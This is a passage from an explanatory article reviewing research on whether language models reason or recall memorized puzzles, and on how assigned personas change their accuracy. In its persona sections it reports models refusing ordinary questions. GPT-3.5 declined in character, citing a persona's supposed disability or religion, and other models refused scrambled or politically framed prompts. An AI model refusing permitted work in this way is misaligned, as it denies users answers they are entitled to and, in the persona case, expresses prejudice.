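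The same team published all 20 puzzles with their solutions in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026). In one of them, a basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colors apart by touch 85% of the time picks an apple and says it is green. The probability that he is right is 17/44, or about 39%, rather than the tempting answer of 85%, because there are so many red apples that he calls a red one green more often than he correctly identifies a green one.

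The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 is not evidence of token bias, because the two sets contain different problems and some of the counterintuitive ones are harder. In one, two players look at 100 hidden coins in different orders until one of them has seen two heads. The solution divides the game into four cases and adds up a long series for each, which a model can hardly do if it has to answer immediately.

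Other answers depend on how the reader interprets the wording, so a model could lose marks for a defensible answer. In one puzzle, a thief takes two plants from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and a witness sees that one of them is a petunia. The answer key gives the probability that both are petunias as 1/2, which is correct if the witness glimpsed one plant at random. The probability is 1/3 if the witness learned only that at least one was a petunia. In another puzzle, a contestant who has found 8 million in one envelope can switch to a second envelope. The answer key gives the expected value of switching as 8.06 million, based on prizes in whole millions. If the prize can be any whole number of currency units, which is what the wording seems to mean, the expected value is about 7.93 million, so the contestant should expect to lose money by switching.

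The test for token bias compared some of these puzzles with their famous originals. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, their performance was more than 20% lower on average, and the models without chain of thought generally did worst. Models that rely on matching familiar words would show such a drop, but its size is uncertain. Fewer than twenty puzzles have a famous original, and asking a model each one four times does not enlarge that sample. A new story can also make a problem harder, which is why the researchers left out the envelope puzzle, and other disguises may have added some difficulty too. But some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle despite the disguise, which would make the drop look smaller than it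 would with perfect disguises.

### The golden sheep

The most revealing puzzle in the collection is a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, as *Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics* (2025) describes it, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. The first door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, because the host can always find a goat to show. The remaining door has a 2/3 chance, so the contestant should switch. The mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly refused to accept this until he saw a simulation.

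In the Florence version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a sheep. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognize this "golden sheep", but the host cannot. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. This reveals the ordinary sheep. The contestant can now stay or switch.

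| Behind the first door | Probability | Probability that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The host shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Given that he has done so, the probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is:

(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

The contestant should therefore stay, but several models answered "switch". The text still has three doors, a car, a host who knows where everything is and an offer to switch. Discussions of the classic puzzle with these details advise switching, so a model that recalls the classic answer will give it here too.

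The classic argument still holds for the car, which is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, so a contestant who wants the car should switch. The models may have matched the wording to a memorized answer, or they may have applied a remembered argument without checking which prize the contestant wanted. The study did not include a puzzle with the same logic but no doors or game show, which would help to separate these explanations. The golden sheep puzzle is also altered rather than disguised, because its logic differs from the original, but the researchers appear to have counted it in their 20% figure.

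### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) use a much easier problem called "Alice in Wonderland", which they first released in May 2024. Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. The versions of the problem differ only in the numbers.

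The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was nearly always right with one set of numbers and nearly always wrong with another. This held under three sets of instructions, including one to think carefully. Averaged over all the sets of numbers, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

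To find out what was going wrong, the researchers kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions about how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models did well on all three, whatever the numbers, so they could read the problem, add, and work out that Alice is a girl. The easier questions don't require seeing the family from the brother's side and counting Alice among his sisters. The models probably failed at that step, but these results don't explain why some numbers made it so much harder than others.

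The researchers ran each version at least 30 times, and the swings are too large and consistent to be random variation between runs. But the researchers did not predict which numbers would cause trouble, so the results show that the models are unreliable without establishing token bias as Jiang and colleagues define it.

A published test can lose its value if models are trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem, was nearly perfect on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but it did badly on a new version that mentions both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original had entered Claude's training data. To see whether that could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but remained poor on the new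 one. Leaked examples could therefore have caused the pattern in Claude, but the experiment does not show that they did.

Nezhurina and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. On a version about friends instead of siblings, o1-mini (September 2024) was right 53% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was right 59% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. Two other OpenAI models from the same period, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on three newer versions of the problem, and their accuracy changed much less when the numbers in the problem changed. The researchers could not rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training.

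### Altered puzzles on newer models

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 famous puzzles and made each one trivial by changing as little text as possible. One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The puzzle asks whether they can all end up the same color, and the answer is no. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, which turns the whole island maroon, so the answer is yes.

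For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers had language models write another version with the same logic in a new setting, and then checked the results. For instance, the chameleons became soccer fans who change teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five of the nine models tested on this set.

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
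| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The last two columns are a real test of token bias, because the logic is the same in both and word-matching predicts which version models will do better on. All nine models did better when the text no longer resembled the famous puzzle. The difference was 19 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 5 for o3, or about three puzzles out of 64. On these 64 puzzles, o3 also did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals, although on the full set of 97 its score fell from 88% to 74%. The reworded puzzles may be somewhat clearer than the easy ones, which could explain part of the improvement.

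In *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), o3 did considerably worse, solving 60% of 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58% and GPT-4o solved 30%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Some errors on this test are not signs of recall. One riddle asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald, which a model could easily miss without having memorized anything.

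The strongest evidence of recall in newer models comes from riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. The models averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, averaging 51% on the real riddles and 81% on the altered ones.

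The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Recall would produce these opposite effects, but general ability or difficulty would not. The models did not use their reasoning modes, though, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Models that reason first may do much better. Even without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller drop than the others and scored 91% overall.

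Two other tests from 2026 found little or no loss in some models. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, 1,000 pairs of school mathematics problems in which only the names and numbers differed. With chain of thought, its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the changed versions. The model got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the changed version right in 5. McNemar's test gives:

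z = (5 − 18) / √(5 + 18) = −2.71

This is statistically significant, but that overstates the evidence because many of the 1,000 pairs are variants of the same original problem. The loss is also small, at 1.3 percentage points. Kutakh reviews research in which earlier models lost up to 15% on the same kind of change.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order or mixing in a second problem. In nearly every case, they told the models how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller open models. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts and the score counts an abstention as an error. The test shows that the best models can handle very strange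 text. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a model that unscrambles a problem recovers the original wording.

### What "not yet genuine reasoners" can mean

The Florence researchers conclude in the abstract of *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", echoing the title of Jiang and colleagues' 2024 paper. But the Florence paper ends with the better, more cautious statement that its evidence does not show that models lack mathematical ability.

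The Florence researchers themselves cite AI successes in mathematics competitions and research. One is a version of Google's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Another is OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (May 2026), a proof about arrangements of points in which many pairs are exactly one unit apart. Olympiad problems are new each year, and a research result is new by definition, so a model cannot get far with either by recalling a published solution. The description "not a genuine reasoner" does not fit these models if it means a system that can only match words to remembered answers.

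One success is enough to show that a system has an ability, provided that luck is not a credible explanation, but its reliability depends on how often it succeeds under ordinary conditions. Someone working on an open problem can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works, whereas a puzzle test counts every attempt. Some of the puzzle results also come from models that had no chance to reason before answering. A model could therefore contribute to research mathematics and still give the wrong advice in the golden sheep puzzle.

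The Florence study gives direct evidence that models can solve some of these puzzles but don't do so reliably. In another experiment, the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the same counterintuitive puzzles. Performance fell by 11% when the prompt stated only a wrong answer, by 7% when it also included a faulty argument that the researchers had written, and by 34% when the faulty argument came from another model's earlier mistake. The puzzles had not changed, so at least some of the new errors were on problems that the models could solve. Chain of thought did not clearly protect against the wrong suggestions. Similarly, Nezhurina and colleagues found fully correct reasoning in some answers from two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they call the ability "fragile" rather than absent.

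Tests on altered puzzles are more useful for predicting where a model will make errors than for deciding whether it really reasons. The risk is greatest when a problem closely resembles a famous one but differs in a detail that changes the answer, especially if the model responds without reasoning first. Jiang and colleagues argue, in effect, that a system that fails when the story changes is not really reasoning. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's physicians would also fail that standard. It also doesn't distinguish a model that fails one disguised puzzle in twenty from one that fails them all, a difference that matters to anyone relying on the answers.

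## Reasoning tests taken under an assigned persona

The experiments described so far changed the words of a problem. Others keep the problem the same and tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. If a model gets a chemistry question right as "a human" but wrong as "a religious person", the difficulty of the chemistry can't explain the difference. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Bias Runs Deep* (2023). The models date from 2023 and the scores are out of date, but later researchers have reused the personas and instructions. The results also show how hard it is to tell prejudice from role simulation.

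### How the test worked

Gupta and colleagues used 19 personas covering disability, religion, race, gender and politics, such as "a physically-disabled person", "an Atheist person" and "a lifelong Republican". They tested each persona on almost 4,000 questions from 24 datasets. Twenty-two come from the MMLU benchmark and cover subjects such as college physics, professional law and world history. The other two test reasoning about sports and the ability to write short Python programs.

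The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, using three instructions. One was "You are [persona]. Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this ..." Another required answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third told the model to stay "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role". They chose these from ten candidates after checking that the model stayed in character. To check this, they described an 18-year-old with a disability, a religion, a race and a hair color, and asked the model about each trait. The candidates they didn't use in the experiment included "You are" followed by the persona alone.

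The user prompt then asked the model to answer the question and show its work. Most of the results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which answered every question three times under each of three instructions, so each score is an average of nine runs. The main baseline was a persona called "Human", which received the same three instructions and scored about as well as the model did with no persona.

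### Which personas scored lower

Across all questions, the physically disabled and religious personas scored more than 35% below the "Human" persona. This figure is relative, so a fall from 60% to 39% counts as 35%. The personas "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" showed no significant drop.

The losses depended on the subject. The religious persona lost 69% on college chemistry but only 11% on high school world history. It did much worse than the atheist persona in the natural sciences and computer science, but about as well in mathematics. The Donald Trump supporter persona scored 27% below the Barack Obama supporter persona on questions about moral scenarios. Several of these gaps match common stereotypes, which random variation would not produce. The disabled persona, by contrast, lost accuracy almost everywhere. It scored significantly below the able-bodied persona on 23 of the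 24 datasets, and its largest loss against "Human" was 64%, on high school world history.

When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether disabled or able-bodied people are better at mathematics, it replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. They take the contrast with its answers under a persona as evidence of a deep bias beneath an appearance of fairness. However, the direct question called for a judgment about a group, which is a different task from playing one of its members.

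*Bias Runs Deep* reports in its abstract that 80% of personas showed bias for GPT-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two figures measure different things. The GPT-3.5 figure is the share of 19 personas that did significantly worse than "Human" on at least one dataset, with scores averaged over nine runs. The GPT-4-Turbo figure comes from a smaller test, with 12 personas, one instruction and one run, in which 5 personas' overall scores differed significantly from that of "Human". In that test, the same was true of 10 of the 12 personas for Llama 2 70B and all 12 for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of these models, and its overall differences from "Human" were small.

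The 80% figure also sets a low bar. If each of 24 independent tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, split evenly between gains and losses, a persona with no real effect would still show at least one significant loss about 46% of the time:

1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 0.46

The actual rate depends on how the researchers handled the repeated runs, but a single significant loss is weak evidence of bias. The African persona, for example, had significant losses on only 4 datasets. Chance cannot explain the results for the disabled, religious and atheist personas, which each had significant losses on at least 83% of the datasets.

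### Refusals in character

GPT-3.5 often declined to answer and gave the persona as the reason. The reasons it gave included a religious person's lack of expertise in physics and a physically disabled person's inability to carry out legal research, do calculations or even read a text about the sociologist Durkheim. These abstentions made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist persona's. For the personas based on race, gender and politics, the share was below 11%.

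Because the scoring counts an abstention as an error, refusals alone could produce a gap as large as the one for the disabled persona. As an invented example, suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right as "Human" and 39 right as the disabled persona. It then makes 61 errors as the disabled persona, about 35 of them refusals. It answers the other 65 questions and gets 39 right, which is 60%, the same accuracy as "Human", so the whole gap comes from refusals.

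The questions a model attempts may be easier than the ones it refuses, so Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had answered. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank, but large gaps remained on some datasets and for other pairs. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona.

That figure is shaky because it comes from one run with one instruction on a dataset of 99 questions, and the researchers picked it as a striking case from many comparisons. A fall from 33 correct answers to 20 would produce it. The broader finding that gaps remain without refusals is more credible, since it does not depend on a single dataset. It also matters more to users, who can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

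Gupta and colleagues could not tell where the refusals came from. A model might learn to refuse from its original training text, or from later training that teaches it to decline some requests. If later training is responsible, the refusals could reflect how a company taught its model to handle sensitive topics more than what the model had learned about disabled people.

### Which added instructions helped

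The researchers tried to remove the gaps by adding to the persona instruction. They tested the additions on two pairs of personas, with four subjects for each pair. The table gives the average gap over the four subjects for some of these additions.

| Addition to the instruction | Disabled persona's loss against able-bodied | Religious persona's loss against atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
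| Make no stereotypical assumptions about the role | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| The person "is an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| A relevant profession, such as "historian" | 6% | 1% |

The instruction about competence nearly halved the gap for the disabled persona, so Gupta and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic when they conclude that the general instructions had "minimal to no effect". But the same instruction did not narrow the gap for the religious persona, and telling the model to avoid stereotypes left most of the gap for both personas.

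Adding a profession to the persona worked far better. For history questions, "a physically-disabled person" became "a physically-disabled historian" and "an able-bodied person" became "an able-bodied historian". The disabled persona's loss fell from 71% to 2.5%. The researchers consider this remedy impractical because the developer of a general assistant can't know in advance which subjects someone will ask about. The result still helps narrow down the cause.

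The prompt still contained the words "physically-disabled", so a large gap should have remained if those words directly triggered refusals and wrong answers. The result counts against the simplest form of word-matching, in which a label triggers a response whatever else the prompt contains. A more flexible form is still possible, because "historian" also appears near correct statements about history and could influence the answer more than the label does. Prompt noise is not a good explanation either, since the gap shrank in all eight comparisons.

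Role simulation and stereotype association both predict this result. Under role simulation, a model imitating a historian should answer the questions because a historian knows history, disabled or not. Under stereotype association, if the prompt says only that someone is disabled, the model has to infer what that person knows and may rely on a stereotype. Adding a profession leaves less to infer. The experiment cannot separate the explanations because the added profession changes both the role and the assumptions that come with it.

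Neither explanation easily accounts for the effect of the phrase "an expert in the subject", which also describes a competent person but helped only the religious persona. The instruction came before the question, so "the subject" may have failed to help because it did not yet refer to anything. The model may also have responded to the particular word "historian" and not just to the idea of competence. An experimenter could test this second possibility by naming the field without the profession, as in "a physically disabled person who knows a great deal about history".

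### Whether the instruction changes the task

The most serious objection to treating this experiment as a test of token bias is that the persona instruction changes what counts as correct. A model told to mirror someone's knowledge and abilities arguably has to answer a chemistry question as that person would, so a wrong answer could be a success at the assigned task. The other two instructions do not mention knowledge, but "strict accordance with the nature of this identity" also suggests that the identity should affect the answers.

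Gupta and colleagues reply that there is "no justifiable reason" for any of the 19 personas to score lower on any of the datasets. This is convincing as a standard of fairness. Being disabled does not stop someone from knowing world history, and answers that assume it does express a prejudice, even if the prompt asked the model to play a part.

The reply does not show what caused the lower scores, however. Few people know college physics, professional law and medicine, so a faithful imitation of almost anyone would do badly on this test. If GPT-3.5 had limited itself to what a person would know, the "Human" persona should have lost accuracy too, but it did not, although it received the same instructions. Those instructions alone were therefore not enough to lower the score, and the label also had to suggest some limitation.

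This suggests that the instruction gives the model a reason to let the persona affect its answers, while a stereotype determines which personas it treats as less able. The refusals fit this account, since a model accurately imitating a physically disabled person would have no trouble reading a sociology text. The role-play reflects prejudice, but the result does not show that the label would harm the model's answers as much without the instruction.

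The strength of the effect varied with the instruction. Under one of the three, the disabled persona's average loss against "Human" was 53%, compared with 40% over all three. For the Trump supporter, the loss against the Obama supporter in programming rose from 49% to 72%. A developer normally uses only one instruction, so an average over several can understate the loss in a particular application.

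When the researchers combined an identity that had greatly reduced accuracy with one that had not, as in "a physically disabled man", the score was between the two. When they combined two identities that had each greatly reduced accuracy, the score was higher than for either alone. The persona of a physically disabled religious person, for example, scored higher than that of a physically disabled person or a religious person. If each label simply added its own stereotype, two labels should reduce accuracy at least as much as one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each identity offsets the other on questions where only one of them lowers accuracy. The unusual combination may also make a stock response less likely, which would suggest that the exact wording has some effect.

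### Comparing identities with arbitrary details

The experiment did not include a persona with an irrelevant detail, such as a favorite color, so it is unclear how much accuracy a model loses simply because it has a more specific character to play. *Principled Personas* tested such personas on nine open models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The prompts were short, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is red", and did not tell the model to match the persona's abilities.

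These arbitrary details had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on whether the prompt gave a name or a color. At most, they lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Those figures use the worst result from a group of 12 names or 6 colors, which exaggerates the effect, but names and colors also lowered accuracy on average. A persona can reduce accuracy even when it suggests no stereotype about knowledge. A small loss for a religious or racial persona is therefore not evidence of prejudice unless it exceeds the loss from an arbitrary detail.

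The same study found evidence of role simulation, in which models adjust their answers to a persona's supposed knowledge. The prompts gave personas an education level, from "uneducated" to graduate school. In the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, accuracy rose with education in 51% to 88% of the tasks. Across all nine models, however, each step up in education added an average of 0.7 percentage points. These adjustments were much smaller than the losses that Gupta and colleagues found for some personas.

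The researchers also told the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. This instruction made the two largest models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to names and colors, but it did not help the smaller ones. So although similar instructions failed with GPT-3.5, they may work with more capable models.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) later tested how much the exact persona instruction matters. They compared two of Gupta and colleagues' three instructions with two plainer ones, "You are" plus the persona and the persona alone. They tested 41 personas, including occupations and identities, on five small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also varied the wording of the question and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. This gave 48 combinations.

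Results were generally most stable when the system prompt contained only the persona, and least stable with the two longer instructions. The wording of the question mattered even more. In every model, switching from a stable combination of system prompt and question wording to an unstable one changed which personas ranked best and worst. Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest model, had an average accuracy of 35%, and changing the combination moved a persona's accuracy by 3.7 points on average, compared with 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B.

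Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that researchers cannot rely on differences between personas to show that a model has a particular bias, because small changes to the setup can reverse them. This is a good reason to distrust rankings in which personas differ by a point or two. It weakens the main GPT-3.5 results less, because the largest losses there were many times greater and remained in averages over three instructions. The comparison also does not isolate the instruction's effect, since the unstable combination included a higher temperature and a request for the model to consider its persona and explain its answer.

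Other evidence suggests that the large losses do not occur in every model. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found a gap of only 2.2% between the best and worst gender personas for Gemini 1.5 Pro on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that the size of such gaps also depends on how a prompt signals the identity.

### Judging political evidence in character

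Personas may have more influence on questions where people disagree. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's handling of information is shaped by wanting to reach a particular conclusion, such as one that agrees with their political party. People can also be motivated to be accurate, and then the quality of the arguments should matter more than which party makes them.

In *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) argue that personas produce a similar effect. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding as showing that giving a model traits such as a political affiliation or a gender affected its results on the tasks in ways similar to motivated reasoning in people.

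*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect on opinions. The models played a social media user with neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning views and decided whether to endorse political messages. They generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques when the user was neutral. Partisan personas made their endorsements more polarized, especially for those messages. This is not token bias, because there is no correct answer to whether a user should endorse a message, and left- and right-leaning users would be expected to endorse different ones. It is more worrying when a persona changes how a model evaluates evidence, because the evidence supports the same conclusion whoever reads it.

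Pate and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning in models without personas. They repeated four political opinion studies from 2013 to 2016 with ten models from five families, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it. People who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, but expecting to justify their opinion of the law did not change people's ratings.

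The researchers gave the models the same texts and questions and checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same among models. They used a correlation that would be 1 if people and models ranked the conditions in the same order and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, three were significant, and the highest was 0.53. They conclude that models without personas do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

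Abstentions limited this work too. Pate and colleagues left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study. Claude Haiku 4.5 was excluded from all four studies. Refusals also depended on the condition. In the energy law study, Claude 3 Haiku mostly failed to answer when the prompt mentioned justifying a party affiliation, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to answer when the prompt gave no motivation. In a follow-up with the five models not designed for reasoning, asking for reasons before the answer produced far more responses, but they did not resemble the human results any more closely.

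The lack of an effect is not surprising, because these models had no party loyalty. Where the original results were split by party, the researchers compared the models with Democratic respondents, reasoning that most models lean left. But a slight lean is not an identity that someone wants to defend, so the result is compatible with the findings of Dash and colleagues. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivations a model displays may depend heavily on its persona.

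They also tried personas in one study, with a subset of the models. Each persona had ten traits, including gender, race, party and ideology, in proportions that matched the original participants. The models rated their support for fracking or carbon nanotubes after reading scientific information, which in some conditions came with politicized doubts about the science. The personas changed the models' answers, but the pattern still did not match the human one. All correlations were below 0.24, and none was significant.

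This result is limited evidence against persona-induced motivated reasoning because the researchers compared average support across a mixed sample of personas, which could easily hide the effect. If Democratic personas moved one way and Republican personas the other, the shifts could cancel out. A more direct test would give both personas the same evidence and compare how often each interprets it correctly when the right conclusion favors its own party and when it favors the other. Even then, a partisan pattern could be role simulation. Telling the model to put accuracy ahead of staying in character would help show whether it can set the role aside.

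## Bare identity labels on knowledge tests, grading and salary advice

Gupta and colleagues told models to mirror a persona's knowledge and abilities, which gave the models a reason to answer badly. A bare label such as "You are a female" gives no such reason. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested bare labels on models that answered exam questions, graded a user's answers and gave salary advice. The four models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. The labels had almost no detectable effect on the exam, some effect on grading and a clear effect on salary advice.

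### Five significant results out of 720

The exam had 1,800 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 18 subjects. The system prompt gave the model a sex (male or female), an ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) or a migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee). It also told the model to reply with only the letter of the correct answer, so the model could not write out a chain of thought.

The researchers compared every pair of labels within each group, separately for each model and subject. There is one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnicities and three pairs of migrant statuses, so the number of tests is:

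(1 + 6 + 3) × 4 models × 18 subjects = 720

Only five of these tests showed a significant difference, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The correction was mild, because it seems to have multiplied each p-value by the number of pairs in the group (at most six) rather than by 720.

Five significant results in 720 tests could be consistent with labels that make no difference, even though a false-positive rate of exactly 5% would produce 36. The exact version of McNemar's test has a rate well below 5% when there are few discordant pairs. If five discordant pairs are all in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant. With six it is 0.031, so a comparison needs at least six discordant pairs in the same direction to be significant. With eight discordant pairs, only a split of eight to none is significant, and chance produces that 0.8%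 of the time. If all 720 comparisons had eight discordant pairs and the labels made no difference, the expected number of false positives would be 5.6.

The same arithmetic makes small effects hard to detect. If a label made a model lose an average of three questions in every hundred and had no other effect, the loss would reach six questions in only about 8% of subjects, so the test would rarely detect it. A loss of a third, like the one Gupta and colleagues found for the physically disabled persona, would produce twenty or more discordant pairs in most subjects and would be hard to miss. The exam results therefore rule out large effects of these labels, but not small ones.

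Combining the subjects gives a more sensitive check. The table averages the published scores over all 1,800 questions.

| Model | No label | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.1% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 70.2% | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68.1% | 66.6% | 67.6% |

The largest gap between the sexes is one percentage point, or 18 questions, for Mixtral. It would be statistically significant if Mixtral got no more than 84 questions right under only one of the two labels, but that number can't be determined from the published scores. Either way, the effect is small, and the other three models show slight gaps in the opposite direction.

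This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found large drops in scores for disability and religion, not gender. Sorokovikova and colleagues did not test disability or religion, so a bare label such as "You are physically disabled" might have lowered scores in their tests too.

### Larger tests of knowledge

Asking far more questions makes small effects easier to detect. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models. This is a different team from the one that studied option letters. The roles included 112 occupations as well as relationships such as "mother" and "friend". Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most had no significant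 effect, and a few lowered accuracy.

Gender made little difference here too. The model did slightly better in masculine roles such as "father" than in feminine ones such as "mother", and best in neutral ones such as "parent". The share of men in an occupation did not predict how accurate the model was when playing that occupation.

A model that answered every combination with all four prompt templates gave more than 1.5 million answers, enough to detect tiny differences. Scores were 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the field of the question, such as a lawyer for a legal question, than with roles that did not (p < 0.01), an effect too small to detect with 100 questions. The analysis did not adjust for question difficulty, so part of the difference could arise because the fields with more matching roles had easier questions.

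Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably if they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. When they trained classifiers to pick a role in advance, the choices were barely better than random ones. Prompt noise would produce this pattern, since a model with 162 attempts at a question will often get it right at least once. They also found only a weak correlation between a role word's frequency and accuracy in every model, whereas a simple form of word-matching might predict that common words would work better than rare ones.

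Noise probably doesn't explain all of the effect of identity labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", which show how much a model's behavior varies when the wording changes but the role does not. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets, including questions about mathematics and history.

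### Mathematics problems and random labels

Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, controlled for noise by comparing identity labels with random strings of characters. They gave eight open models 1,000 multiple-choice school mathematics problems. The system prompt began "You are a helpful American assistant", with either a random string or one of 21 labels, such as "Female" or "Hispanic", placed before "American". The prompt also told the model to "closely embody your identity", so this was not quite a bare label, although it did not mention knowledge or abilities.

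In four of the eight models, the real labels moved the score significantly further from the baseline than the random strings did. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 1,000 for those four. The last column is the average change across all 21 labels, in either direction, as a percentage of the baseline.

| Model | No label | Lowest score | Highest score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
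| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 (physically disabled) | 307 (straight) | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 207 (Pacific Islander) | 267 (male) | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 351 (straight) | 374 (Asian) | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 584 (gay) | 599 (male and non-binary) | 0.7% |

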